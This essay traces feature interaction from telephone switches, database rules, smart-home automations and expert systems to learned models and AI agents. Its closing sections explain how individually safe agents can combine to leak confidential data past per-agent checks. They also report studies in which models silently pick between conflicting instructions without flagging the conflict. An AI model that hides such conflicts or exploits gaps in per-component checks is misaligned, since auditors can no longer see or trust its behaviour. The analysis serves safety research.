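Two footnotes in Cisco's manual show the limits of such tables. One concerns Anonymous Call Rejection, Call Forwarding Unconditional (which forwards every call) and Distinctive Ringing Call Waiting (which gives calls from selected numbers a special ring or tone).

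According to the table, distinctive ringing has priority over rejection and forwarding, and rejection has priority over forwarding. But if a subscriber has all three, forwarding has priority over the other two, although an engineer who had checked all three pairs would have expected it to come last. Suppose Carol has rejection and forwarding, so the switch refuses anonymous callers. If she adds distinctive ringing, the switch will forward those callers instead.

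The other footnote concerns Do Not Disturb and Call Forwarding on Busy. When both are active, the switch forwards every call, whether or not the line is busy, presumably because it treats a line with Do Not Disturb as busy. The precedence table does not cover this case because the two features act at different checkpoints. Some subscribers may like having their calls go to a secretary while they rest, but the name "Call Forwarding on Busy" would not lead them to expect it.

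The table also ranks only the features of a single subscriber. It therefore offers no help with Alice's call screening and Bob's forwarding.

### Features as boxes in a chain

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave wanted a design that let engineers add features without rewriting the old ones. They had the idea for Distributed Feature Composition, usually shortened to DFC, in December 1996 and published it in 1998, according to a history of the project also titled *Distributed Feature Composition*.

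In DFC, each feature is a separate program called a *box*. A call is a chain of boxes between two telephones, and the links of the chain are like small telephone calls of their own. Suppose Alice calls Carol. Bond, Cheung and colleagues, in *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, describe the parts of the design, which work together roughly as follows:

1. Alice's telephone sends a setup signal that contains her address and Carol's.
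2. A program called the router chooses the first box. Its choice depends on the two addresses, the features that each person subscribes to, the precedence of those features, and a record in the signal of where the call has already been.
3. The box receives the signal. If it has nothing to do, it passes the signal on, and the router chooses the next box.
4. When no boxes remain, the router connects the chain to Carol's telephone.
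5. Later signals, such as a busy signal or the end of the call, travel along the chain in either direction. Each box they reach can act on them or pass them on.

When a box has nothing to do, the call must proceed as if the box were not there. A box must also be able to work without help, and it has no information about what is at the other end of its links. Programmers can therefore write Voice Mail without mentioning any other feature. The router contains all the information about how features fit together.

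The order of the boxes can change the result. Suppose Carol has Voice Mail and Call Blocking, and she has blocked Alice. Zave describes a version of Call Blocking in which a blocked caller hears ringing although no telephone rings.

If Voice Mail comes first, it receives Alice's setup signal and passes it on to Call Blocking. Call Blocking finds Alice on the list, so it ends the chain there and sends a ringing signal back to her. This signal passes through Voice Mail, which waits for Carol to answer. When nobody does, Voice Mail offers to take a message, and Alice leaves one that Carol did not want.

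If Call Blocking comes first, it receives the setup signal, finds Alice on the list and sends back the ringing signal. Voice Mail never becomes part of the call, and Alice hears ringing until she gives up.

An engineer can get rid of the unwanted message by changing only the precedence of the two programs. Callers who are not on the list get the same treatment in either order.

Signals from the called telephone pass through the boxes in the opposite order. If Bob's Call Waiting box is next to his telephone and his forwarding box comes before it, Call Waiting receives the busy signal first and handles Carol's call. If another call arrives while Carol is waiting, Call Waiting cannot handle it and passes the busy signal back to the forwarding box, which sends the call to the secretary. The result is the same as on Cisco's switch, but neither box needs information about the other.

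### What the order leaves people to decide

Zave gives a harder example with five features that a subscriber should be able to use in any combination. They are Voice Mail, Call Blocking, Selective Call Forwarding (which redirects certain calls), Parallel Ringing (which rings several telephones at once), and Quiet Time (which asks callers whether their call is urgent and disconnects them if it is not).

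Five boxes can stand in 120 different orders. Zave lists four things that might go wrong, and each restricts the order, counting from the caller's end:

- Call Blocking must come before Voice Mail, or blocked callers can leave messages.
- Voice Mail must come before Selective Call Forwarding, or it will no longer be part of a redirected call that nobody answers.
- Selective Call Forwarding must come before Quiet Time, or Quiet Time may disconnect a caller whose call the subscriber wanted to redirect.
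- Voice Mail must come before Parallel Ringing, or a busy signal from one telephone can trigger it while the others are still ringing.

Three of the 120 orders meet all four requirements. If Quiet Time must also question callers before any telephone rings, only one order remains: Call Blocking, Voice Mail, Selective Call Forwarding, Quiet Time, Parallel Ringing.

The requirements are judgments about what subscribers want. Someone who blocks a former friend might still want to hear his messages, and would need Voice Mail to come before call blocking. DFC makes either order easy to implement, but a person has to think of the situation and choose.

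Some conflicts remain however the boxes are ordered. Alice's screening box has already let her call through by the time Bob's forwarding box changes the call's destination, so rearranging either person's boxes would not help. Zave covered features that change addresses in a separate 2004 paper. *About Feature Interaction* describes the solution as a set of principles based on users' needs, together with system-wide conventions.

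### AT&T's experience with the design

AT&T used DFC for the advanced features of CallVantage, its first public internet telephone service. The team delivered eleven features for the first customer trial within two months of starting. The service eventually had 100,000 customers and won two industry awards for its voice quality and features. The same team then used DFC for AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, which carried millions of user minutes each working day.

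Bond and colleagues report that CallVantage had 15 named features and that a typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes. They analyzed the interactions while writing the requirements and programs, and found very few bugs in the feature code. Most of the maintenance work came from other companies' immature internet telephone equipment. They struggled constantly with speed but eventually brought it close to that of other systems.

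This is better evidence than most detection methods had, because the features worked for paying customers over a long period. But it comes from the people who built the system, and they do not say how many interactions they prevented or how many led to customer complaints. CallVantage also had 15 features, all written by one team, while older switches had hundreds. The team could choose a sensible order for the boxes because it knew what each one did.

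Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) met resistance even within AT&T. Bond and colleagues call it "a radical and unpopular technology" in the industry, because it put the independence of features ahead of performance and existing standards. They had more success when they adapted it to the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), the main standard for setting up internet calls. The Java standard for programs that handle SIP calls later incorporated DFC.

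The organizers of the 2014 Dagstuhl seminar, who included Zave, judged that such designs had been the most successful answer to the problem in telephony. They attributed this success to *serial execution*, in which features act one after another. The same rule applies to every feature engineers add, so nobody has to specify each interaction separately. This works because a telephone call is mostly a single line of communication between people. The organizers warned that the approach doesn't carry over to systems whose parts act in parallel, such as the software in a car.

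### Did internet telephony end the problem?

Many of the interactions in the Bellcore benchmark came from old equipment, so it was reasonable to hope that new equipment would remove them. Lennox and Schulzrinne examined this hope in 2000, when engineers were designing internet telephony from scratch. Some causes did disappear or become less important:

- **Scarce signals.** An internet telephone can send an explicit request to transfer a call to a certain person, so it does not need to rely on a flash. Engineers can add new signals without replacing the old equipment.
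- **Scarce addresses.** A telephone number may stand for a person, a household, a device or the party who pays. Internet addresses are so plentiful that each can have its own.
- **Scarce equipment.** Several people can hold a conference without a bridge, the device over which Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling competed.

Calder and colleagues add that services on the new networks can communicate with each other directly, which would make negotiation much easier.

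But most of these improvements also cause trouble. If addresses cost almost nothing, a caller whom Carol has blocked can use another one. He can also forge an address, because the network no longer has a trusted telephone company at each end. The boy whose parents blocked a number would not need call forwarding, because his device could contact the other person's device directly and bypass the server that holds the list. In the old network, the switch could keep a 911 call connected after the caller hung up. An internet telephone controls its own calls, so the network cannot do this unless the telephone also keeps the call open.

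Lennox and Schulzrinne also found conflicts between features that are all meant to help. Suppose a server looks for Bob by ringing several of his devices at once and connects the caller to whichever answers first. If one device forwards its calls to voice mail, the voice mail system picks up immediately and the server stops ringing the telephone next to Bob, so callers can never reach him. In another case, two servers each have instructions for a call that nobody answers within a set time. One forwards the call to voice mail, and the other sends back a web page with other ways to reach the person. Which server acts may depend on the precision of their clocks.

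The most important change was in who wrote the features. Competing organizations might control different parts of the same call and have no interest in cooperating. Subscribers could also write features, in a simple language that Lennox and Schulzrinne were developing for them. The two researchers expected these "amateur feature designers" to overlook interactions, through ignorance or haste, and to leave other companies to deal with the results.

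They suggest four remedies. Callers could state what they want, for example that nobody should forward the call or that only a human should answer. This works only if the receiving system recognizes the request, and it makes every feature harder to write. Reliable proof of identity would defeat forged and disposable addresses, but only if people stopped accepting calls without it. A firewall could stop devices from bypassing a screening server. Finally, an outside company could place test calls under various conditions so that subscribers could check how their own features behaved. These tests need no specifications, but they cover only the conditions the testers think of.

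Zave's answer in her FAQ to whether the new technology would make the problem go away was "Not a chance." She expected internet services to be far more complex than anything on the old network, and some of her examples came with the new services. In one, Alice's office number forwards to a mobility service, which sends her calls wherever she is. When she is in her office, the service sends them back to the office number, creating a loop. In another, a conference server calls Alice, and her Find Me feature plays an announcement telling the caller to wait while it looks for her. The server treats the announcement as a person answering, prompts for a PIN, receives none and hangs up before she can reach the telephone.

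Even overloaded signals, the one cause that Zave thought internet technology would relieve, did not disappear completely. Internet callers still use keypad tones to operate menus. In one of her examples, a family on a conference call adds its travel service, but the conference feature absorbs the tones, so nobody can use the service's menu. *About Feature Interaction* lists a 2007 paper on such conflicts in internet telephony and a 2011 paper on features that act in the middle of a call, a category it calls the "most difficult and most mysterious." Cisco's precedence tables for a softswitch also date from 2007.

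Some feature interaction researchers took their methods beyond telephony. *Considering Side Effects in Service Interactions in Home Automation*, by Wilson, Kolberg and Magill, applies a run-time approach to household appliances. Other researchers encountered the problem independently in cars, web services and families of related software products. By 2014, the Dagstuhl organizers found that people working on similar problems in different areas were largely unaware of one another. They wrote that the problem was "far from being solved" and planned a catalog of interaction patterns and solutions that researchers in all these areas could use.

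## Do other large collections of rules behave the same way?

Suppose a home has two automation rules. One turns on the heater when the room is cold, and the other opens a motorized window when the room is warm. The heater warms the room until the window opens, the cold air turns the heater on again, and the cycle repeats without end. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes this loop and points out that neither rule contains it.

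Rules in a bank's database can fail differently. Suppose a bank has these two:

- Raise any interest rate between 1 and 2 percent to 2 percent.
- When the bank has more than 1,000 customers in San Francisco, add one percentage point to every San Francisco account that holds more than $5,000 and earns less than 3 percent.

The 1,001st San Francisco customer opens an account with $6,000 at 1.5 percent, so both rules apply. If the database applies the minimum rate first, the rate rises to 2 percent, and the bonus then raises it to 3. If it applies the bonus first, the rate rises to 2.5 percent, and the minimum has no effect. The bank may never have considered which rate it meant to pay.

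Both rules are examples from Baralis and Widom's 1994 paper *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*. Database researchers went further than telephone engineers in proving that such behavior could not happen.

### Proving that database rules will settle

After a user changes some data, a database of this kind looks for a rule whose condition has become true, carries out the rule's action, and looks again. It stops when no rule applies. Because each action changes the data, it can make other rules' conditions true or false. Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein named three desirable properties in the title of a 1992 paper:

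- **Termination:** the rules always stop eventually.
- **Confluence:** the final data are the same whichever order the rules run in.
- **Observable determinism:** the order makes no difference to what users see along the way, such as the output of a query.

*Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes a later warning from the same researchers that rule processing "can become a nightmare" for the programmer. Their remedy was *static analysis*, in which a program examines the rules before anyone installs them.

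To check termination, the program draws a graph with a point for each rule. It draws an arrow from one rule to another if the first rule's action might make the second rule's condition true. If the arrows form no loop, the rules are guaranteed to stop.

Deciding where the arrows belong is difficult. According to Baralis and Widom, the 1992 method only superficially compared what one rule changes with what another depends on. Suppose the bank adds a rule that cuts the interest rate to zero on any account with less than $500. This rule and the minimum-rate rule both depend on interest rates and both change them, so the 1992 method could not rule out an endless loop. But the low-balance rule can never set off the minimum-rate rule, because the first only sets rates to zero and the second acts only on rates between 1 and 2 percent.

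Baralis and Widom's method takes account of the values by using algebra to work out what one rule's action could add to the data that satisfy another rule's condition. Here, any new data would need a rate that was both zero and greater than 1 percent. That is impossible, so the program leaves out the arrow and proves that the two rules terminate.

Confluence is harder to check directly, because a program can't try every order of the rules on every possible database. Instead, it checks whether each pair of rules *commutes*, meaning that neither rule can switch the other on or off or change the effect of the other's action. Baralis and Widom proved that if every pair commutes, the whole set is confluent, so checking pairs is enough for this property however many rules there are.

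These guarantees come with false alarms. The low-balance rule and the minimum-rate rule fail the test for commuting, because raising a rate can set off the low-balance rule. Yet an account with $400 and a 1.5 percent rate ends up with a rate of zero in either order. If the minimum-rate rule runs first, it raises the rate to 2 percent, and the low-balance rule then cuts it to zero. If the low-balance rule runs first, it cuts the rate to zero, where it stays.

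Some false alarms are unavoidable, since no program can decide in every case whether the algebraic conditions contradict each other. Baralis and Widom also saw no way to relax the requirement that every pair of rules commute unless programmers could give the rules priorities. Many databases also limited how many rules could run in succession. This cruder safeguard stops endless loops, but it can also cut off a long calculation that would have finished.

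A clean result from this analysis proves that the problem is absent, but a warning may be mistaken. With Felty and Namjoshi's program for telephone features, a warning was proof of a problem, but a clean result could miss one. Database researchers could do better because all the rules were in one formal language and could only insert, delete or update data. Termination and confluence also mean the same thing for every set of rules, so nobody had to write down what each rule was for.

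That convenience also means the program can miss a conflict. The customer with $400 always ends up with no interest, so the program has no ambiguity to report. But if the bank has advertised a minimum of 2 percent, the customer will still complain. Finding this conflict would require a statement of what the minimum rate was supposed to guarantee, just as telephone engineers needed one for call screening.

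### Rules in the home

Home automation adds a difficulty that databases don't have, because rules can affect each other through the physical world. Marghalani and colleagues distinguish three ways for this to go wrong:

- **Direct contradiction.** Two rules give the same device opposite commands, such as a cooling rule and an energy-saving rule for one air conditioner.
- **A shared physical condition.** One rule changes something like the temperature, which sets off another rule, as with the heater and the window.
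- **A chain of devices.** An energy-saving rule turns off a smart plug at night. The security camera gets its power from that plug, so a second rule that turns on the camera when everybody is away has no effect.

Another of their chains has three rules. The first sends a robot vacuum around the apartment on a schedule. The second sets a "somebody is here" flag when the entrance hall sensor detects movement, and the third unlocks the front door if the flag is on during the day. If the vacuum passes the sensor during the day while nobody is home, the front door unlocks.

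The door opens only if all three rules are present but, as with the metro train's three features, the fault is an interaction between just two of them. The vacuum causes the second rule to set a flag incorrectly. A tester who installed only those two rules might well ignore the incorrect flag, because the door would stay shut.

Many conflicts between smart-home rules have close counterparts in telephony. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) classifies these conflicts by whether they affect a rule's trigger, condition or action. In an "actuator race", two rules send contradictory commands to one device, much as Call Waiting and Call Forwarding on Busy compete for one call. In "loop triggering", two rules set each other off, like two customers who forward their calls to each other. A "goal conflict" is harder to spot because the rules may use different devices. For example,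 one rule might turn on the heater while another opens the window because the room is too dark.

Marghalani and colleagues also measured how often rules conflict by simulating a building with 70 apartments and 203 rules. The rules came from public repositories and the documentation of two home automation platforms, SmartThings and Home Assistant. Of these rules, 88 (43 percent) were involved in a conflict. Thirty-nine apartments had at least one such rule, and 12 had three or more conflicts.

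This is a high rate for apartments that average fewer than three rules each. Marghalani and colleagues consider their distribution representative of real homes, but they chose which rules to combine and adapted some of them to fit. The result is good evidence that ordinary published rules can easily conflict when used in the same home, but weaker evidence of how often they conflict where residents choose their own rules and can delete any that cause problems.

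The causes of the conflicts may be more informative than the total. Of the 88 conflicting rules, 38 directly contradicted another rule, 31 conflicted through a shared physical condition and 19 through a chain of devices. Someone who looked only for opposite commands to the same device could therefore miss the conflicts involving more than half of these rules.

In a further experiment, Marghalani and colleagues tested how much a reader can learn from the rules alone. They gave the rules to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, which identified 42 of the 88 conflicting rules. When they also gave it a map of the devices, showing where each one was and what it affected, it identified 70, but its false alarms rose from 14 to 20. With three examples of conflicts added to its instructions, it identified 79.

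Even with the map but without the examples, the model caught only 16 of 31 conflicts that involved a shared physical condition, compared with 34 of 38 direct contradictions. A newer model might do better and guess unaided that a vacuum sets off motion sensors. But the rules don't include which plug powers the camera, so somebody has to supply that information.

### Forwarding an encrypted email

In Zave's example, two email features conflicted when the automatic reply bypassed the remailer and revealed Bob's identity to Alice. Apel and colleagues describe another such conflict, from an email system that Hall studied. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, and Bob's computer automatically forwards his mail to Carol. If it has no key for encrypting messages to Carol, it forwards Alice's message as plain text, which anyone who intercepts it can read.

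The designers of forwarding had worked independently of encryption, so their feature did not check whether a message had arrived encrypted. Apel and colleagues express the missing requirement as a formula, which means that a message that arrives encrypted must not leave unencrypted. A program can check that requirement once somebody has thought of it.

These email conflicts resemble Alice's call screening. In each case, one feature protects something on the expected route and another changes the route. Email has no busy lines, flashes or bridges, so this kind of conflict does not depend on telephone equipment.

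### An expert system with 2,500 rules

An *expert system* is a program that applies knowledge collected from specialists, often as if-then rules. A well-known early example, XCON, originally called R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) assemble computers. Customers chose from many components, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that did not work together. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that the program corrected and completed each order and drew diagrams of how its components, about 90 of them, fitted together. DEC's manufacturing division began using it regularly in January 1980.

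Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes the program's growth from inside DEC. It had about 750 rules when it arrived from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. DEC's staff took about a year, with a lot of help from the university, to become able to maintain it, and by then it had about 1,000 rules. By the mid-1980s, it had 2,500 rules, which form over three million pairs, and the staff were continually changing it to accommodate new products. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

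Interactions are likely in such a program because it repeatedly compares its rules with a shared description of the order, chooses one that applies, changes the description and starts again. A new rule may act before an old one, or change something the old one depends on. Some languages for writing these systems give preference to the more specific of two rules. This lets a programmer add an exception without rewriting the general rule, much as Zave's ranking of busy-line features does, but nobody can then tell from the general rule alone when it will act.

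Polit, though, blames DEC's difficulties on a shortage of trained people, not on interactions. Most of the maintenance group were not experts in artificial intelligence, and none of them knew OPS-4, the language the rules were written in. DEC's remedy was a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a lecture page from Middlesex University, instead attributes XCON's problems to the shortcomings of simple rule-based systems. It mentions expensive rewriting to get the program working again, but gives no example of rules that clashed.

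Researchers also developed few methods of analysis that could have shown whether interactions between rules made XCON expensive to change. Baralis and Widom knew of little work on predicting how rules in traditional expert systems would interact, and explained that termination and confluence mattered less in those systems than in databases. XCON is therefore strong evidence that a large rule base is expensive to change, but only weak evidence that interactions are the reason.

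XCON also shows that a large rule base can be worth the trouble. According to Middlesex University, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and people estimated that it was saving DEC $25 million a year. If that accuracy refers to whole orders, XCON made mistakes in about 1,600 to 4,000 of them.

### What the collections share

Anyone who knows the notation can understand a single rule in these collections, but can't determine its full effect from that rule alone. The rules act on shared things, such as a telephone line, an interest rate, the temperature of a room, or the description of an order, and the effect of each rule depends on what the others have done to those things.

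Exceptions to general rules are also common. The bank pays at least 2 percent, except on small accounts, and a call goes to the number the customer dialed unless somebody has forwarded it. Someone who relies on the general rule may not know about the exception.

Not every shared resource leads to a conflict. Apel and colleagues think actual interactions are probably far fewer than possible ones, since systems built from features would otherwise be impractical. Some interactions are also useful. In a database, for example, compressing data first reduces the work of encrypting them.

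### Facts instead of actions

Hand-written knowledge bases are a harder comparison. The best known is Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense in a form that a computer can reason with. Published accounts of Cyc's assertions combining to produce unexpected results are hard to find, though one might expect such results because the assertions are readable, very numerous, and can be combined by a program. Nakos and Forbus (2025), in *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture*, argue that a system of this general kind cannot get beyond toy problems without a consistent way of managing its knowledge. Their argument suggests that large knowledge bases are difficult to maintain, but it isn't a record of assertions causing problems in combination.

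There is also a difference of principle. An assertion states something, whereas a feature does something. Suppose a knowledge base contains these three assertions:

- All birds can fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Penguins cannot fly.

Once the program includes a particular penguin, it can conclude that the penguin both can and cannot fly. This happens because the first assertion is false. If every assertion were true, everything that followed from them would be true, however surprising.

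Features can conflict even when each works correctly. Call Waiting, for example, can prevent Call Forwarding on Busy from forwarding calls. Only statements about features can be true or false, such as "callers to a busy line reach the secretary". Researchers who translated features into logic looked for contradictions between such statements.

Ordinary logic also avoids the problem of order, because drawing a conclusion adds to the program's assertions without changing the original ones. The same conclusions can therefore be drawn in any order. The bank's two rules, by contrast, gave different interest rates because whichever acted first changed the data that the other used.

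A program that draws conclusions still has to work in steps, however, which brings back some of the familiar difficulties. Küchenmeister (2025), in *Reliance-based Static Analysis of Existential Rules*, studies rules which state that something exists, such as the rule that every thesis has an examiner who is a professor. If the program applies this rule before it has worked out who the examiner is, it has to invent a nameless professor as a placeholder. Another rule may then identify the real examiner, making the placeholder redundant.

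Küchenmeister therefore draws a graph of the rules, much as database researchers do. One kind of arrow means that applying one rule may give another something new to act on. A second kind means that applying two rules in the wrong order may create redundant placeholders. These don't make the result false, so the problem is milder than the bank's. Rules can also cause endless loops. For example, if a rule says that every person has a mother who is a person, a program could keep adding mothers forever.

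The difference between facts and actions shrinks further when a knowledge base contains *defaults*, which hold unless other information contradicts them. "Birds can usually fly" is better than "all birds can fly", but a program that uses it will conclude that a bird named Tweety can fly, then have to withdraw that conclusion when somebody adds that Tweety is a penguin. This makes the knowledge base non-monotonic, as telephone features are. Much of common sense consists of generalizations with exceptions, so a knowledge base of everyday facts would be hard to write without defaults.

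## What changes when the parts are learned rather than specified?

People wrote down telephone features, database rules and statements such as "birds can usually fly", so others could read them and argue about what they meant. With a machine-learning model, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble a set of examples, and nobody writes the rule that the model ends up following.

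Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that combining such models resembles the telephone problem, except that engineers lack a full statement of what each part should do. (Statisticians also use the term "feature interaction", but for input variables whose joint effect on a model's prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects.)

### A blender on top of a cake

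Their main example is a system that writes captions for photographs, which Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. It consists of three models:

1. A detector lists the objects in the picture, from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a confidence score for each.
2. A language model turns the listed words into 500 plausible sentences, without access to the picture.
3. A ranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

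The system captioned a photograph of a cake made of diapers at a baby shower "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The language model put it into an odd sentence, and the ranker picked that sentence. All three models contributed to the mistake, and no document defined how a model should handle doubtful input from the one before it.

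Kästner and colleagues contrast this with tax software, in which one part computes income, another computes deductions and a third prints the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income part is at fault, because the deductions part computed them correctly from the figure it received. Correcting the income part can't turn a correct return into a wrong one.

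In the captioning system, correcting the detector's output can introduce a new error in the caption. The system captioned one picture "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the picture contained no computer. The researchers then corrected the detector's list by hand, removing the computer and giving full confidence to every object actually present, including a pair of glasses. The new caption described a person wearing the glasses and holding the bear, though the list included no person. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

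The formal definition of a feature interaction depends on written properties that each part always satisfies on its own, and nobody can write such a property for the detector. People may disagree about the right answer, and even when they agree, engineers expect the detector to make some errors, so they measure its accuracy instead. Without a specification, we can't determine whether the blender was one of the detector's expected mistakes or a failure of the other two models to compensate for it.

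The difference is one of degree. Most ordinary software has only informal documentation, but programmers can usually work out a specification when a dispute arises. Models can have partial specifications too, such as a requirement that captions always be short. Kästner and colleagues expect more from careful design of how models communicate and how the system combines their outputs. For example, a self-driving car can always use the lowest speed that any of its components outputs. The captioning system's ranker already combines other models' outputs, but it learned how to do so from examples.

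Since 2021, some developers of language models have published long documents about how their models should behave. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's document. An auditor can check a model's behavior against such rules, which was impossible with the detector. But the rules describe what OpenAI intends, and the model may not always comply, even before anyone combines it with anything else.

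### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

Better specifications would not make separate checks sufficient. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents can each be safe alone and unsafe together. (An AI agent is a model that can act, for instance by opening files or sending email.)

The smallest case has three capabilities, *a*, *b* and the forbidden *c*, and one rule, that *a* and *b* together yield *c*. For example, *a* could be access to a company's confidential files, *b* the ability to send email to outsiders, and *c* a leak of the files.

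To check an agent, a program lists the agent's capabilities and looks for rules whose requirements are all on the list. It adds what those rules yield to the list and repeats until nothing new appears. The agent passes if *c* is not on the final list.

| Checked | Starting list | Does the rule apply? | Final list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | a | No, b is missing | a | Pass |
| Second agent | b | No, a is missing | b | Pass |
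| Both together | a, b | Yes | a, b, c | Fail |

Both passes are correct. The program had the rule and applied it properly, but neither agent alone had everything the rule requires.

Checking agents in pairs is inadequate for the same reason. If a rule requires three capabilities and three agents have one each, every pair passes the check but the three together fail. Fantechi and colleagues' proof about three-way interactions does not apply here, because the harm in Spera's model comes from accumulated capabilities, not from features that disable one another or depend on their order. Capabilities never disappear in the model, so nothing in it corresponds to Call Waiting preventing a call from being forwarded.

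The mathematics is simple, as Spera acknowledges, and security researchers have studied for decades how people can combine permissions to gain access they should not have. The proof shows that a dangerous combination is possible, but not how often one occurs.

Spera reports that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded sequences of tool use contained a step that required several capabilities at once. Such a step is not necessarily dangerous. In Spera's example, a travel system needs both a price and visa clearance before it can book a flight. The figure measures how common such steps are, and Spera does not present it as an accident rate.

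### Guarantees that survive

The theorem also allows guarantees under added assumptions. If every rule requires only one capability, two safe agents are always safe together. If some rules require several capabilities but the auditor has a complete list of the rules, a program can check the whole group of agents in time roughly proportional to the rules' total size. But nobody has such a list for a learned model, whose abilities people often discover by trying it.

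An auditor might hope to keep a list of approved agents that anyone could combine freely. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no such list can permit all the safe pairs and only those. Their proof uses agents like these:

- Sender 1 sends the number 1, and Sender 2 sends the number 2.
- Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, and Receiver 2 does so if it receives a 2.

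Sender 1, Sender 2, Receiver 1 and Receiver 2 are each harmless alone. Sender 1 is safe with Receiver 2, and Sender 2 is safe with Receiver 1, so all four belong on the list. But the list then also permits Sender 1 with Receiver 1, which is unsafe. A stricter list that left out both receivers would be safe, but it would forbid two harmless pairs. Franco and Gershenson stress that safe agents can still be built, and that their objection is to the idea of complete verification.

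*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) states conditions under which guarantees carry over when one agent hands work to another. Roughly, the first agent's output must have the form the second expects and satisfy everything the second assumes, including after the first has recovered from an error. The first must also not be allowed to do anything the second's rules prohibit. These conditions specify the handover. The designers of call screening and call forwarding lacked such a specification when they used "called user" in two senses.

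When agents succeed only most of the time, predicting how often a sequence of them will succeed requires a further assumption about whether they fail on the same tasks. Suppose four agents work in sequence and each succeeds on 75 percent of tasks. If each fails on a different quarter of the tasks, the sequence never succeeds. Multiplying the four rates gives 32 percent, but this is correct only if the failures are independent, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of one model mostly failed on the same tasks. Shared failures make a sequence more likely to succeed when every agent must succeed, but they also make a second copy less useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

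Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring how often stages succeed together. For one sequence of four stages, data on single stages and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least about 25 percent. Adding data on triples raised that minimum to 41 percent. The guarantee covers only the task types, model versions and agent arrangement they measured.

### Four differences from telephone features

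Most AI agents have a *harness*, software that supplies the language model with prompts, memory, tools and skills. An *agent skill* is a packaged set of written instructions that the agent loads when a task seems to call for it. As with telephone features, different people may write and check each component, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) relates conflicts among the components to feature interaction research. But the components differ from telephone features in ways that affect how much of that research applies.

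A telephone switch in a given state normally responds to an event the same way every time, with race conditions as the main exception. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions, and testing takes many more runs. If two components conflict in one run out of a hundred, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the conflict at least once. At 300 runs each, the 14 configurations that cover every pair among 800 features would require 4,200 runs for each task. One observed failure still proves that the conflict exists, as it did for telephones, but one success is now much weaker evidence that the components work together.

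Features also have explicit triggers, which engineers could compare to filter out harmless pairs. A skill has a description instead, and the model decides whether the description fits the task. An auditor therefore can't safely discard a pair of skills just because their subjects seem unrelated. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) examines how agents fail to load relevant skills when they have very many to choose from. If adding skills to the list stops the agent from loading one it used to load, that is a feature interaction, even if the new skills are never used. But a model that correctly ignores an irrelevant skill also avoids any conflict with that skill's instructions.

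Telephone features conflicted over a few signals, and Griffeth could list every meaning of a flash. In an agent, the model typically reads the user's request, the skills, the memory and the tool results as one body of text, and any sentence in it may change how the model interprets another.

Even ordinary programs can conflict when they share text, as Kästner and colleagues show with two add-ons for a blog. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other replaces the characters ":]" with a smiling face. If the second runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and the forecast never appears. An engineer can see this overlap by comparing the two patterns, but when a model interprets the text, there are no fixed patterns to compare, so such conflicts are harder to predict.

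But text also removes the shortage of signals that caused many telephone conflicts. A component's message can include who made a request, what it is for and which instructions take priority. An auditor can read the message, though the model may not follow it.

A language model can detect a conflict and look for a way to resolve it, which is the difference most favorable to AI systems. Call Waiting could not detect that Bob also wanted his calls to reach his secretary. An assistant given both instructions might ask Bob which he preferred, or tell Carol that he was busy and offer her the secretary. Griffeth and Velthuijsen's negotiating agents could do something similar only for conflicts that somebody had foreseen.

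Models often fail to mention conflicts that they can detect. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models with pairs of instructions to adopt incompatible personas. When asked directly whether a model could satisfy both, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72 percent of responses. During an ordinary task, they acknowledged a conflict in only 22 percent, mentioned some tension in another 36 percent, and simply answered in the remaining 42 percent. Every model showed a gap between the two settings, and the gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models tested. *ConInstruct* (2025) likewise found that models were good at detecting conflicting instructions but usually failed to mention them.

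A sensible compromise may be better for a user than a telephone feature's rigid behavior, but a silent one is a problem for an auditor because the test appears to succeed and the conflict stays hidden. A model's choice between two instructions may also change from one run to the next, and it follows no published order of precedence like the one Cisco's engineers could print for their switch.

An auditor can also ask a model to look for conflicts before deployment, but the results depend on how the model is asked. Xie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 OpenAI's whole document and asked for inconsistencies. It returned 16, and human reviewers confirmed none of them, often because a nearby exception resolved the apparent conflict. The 405 rules form over 80,000 pairs, so the researchers then sorted them into 32 groups of related rules, which is a form of filtering. For each conflict, the model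 had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing else in the relevant text resolved the conflict. The model returned 13 conflicts this way, and reviewers confirmed five.

### Does any of this apply to a single model?

The objection that a trained model is not a set of components is largely right about a model on its own. The model's abilities come from one training process and share the same parameters, so there is no base service to which somebody added features one at a time. Kästner and colleagues make the related point that dividing a machine-learning system into parts is optional. Some entrants in the captioning competition trained a single model to do the whole job, so there were no separate checks of its parts to mislead anyone.

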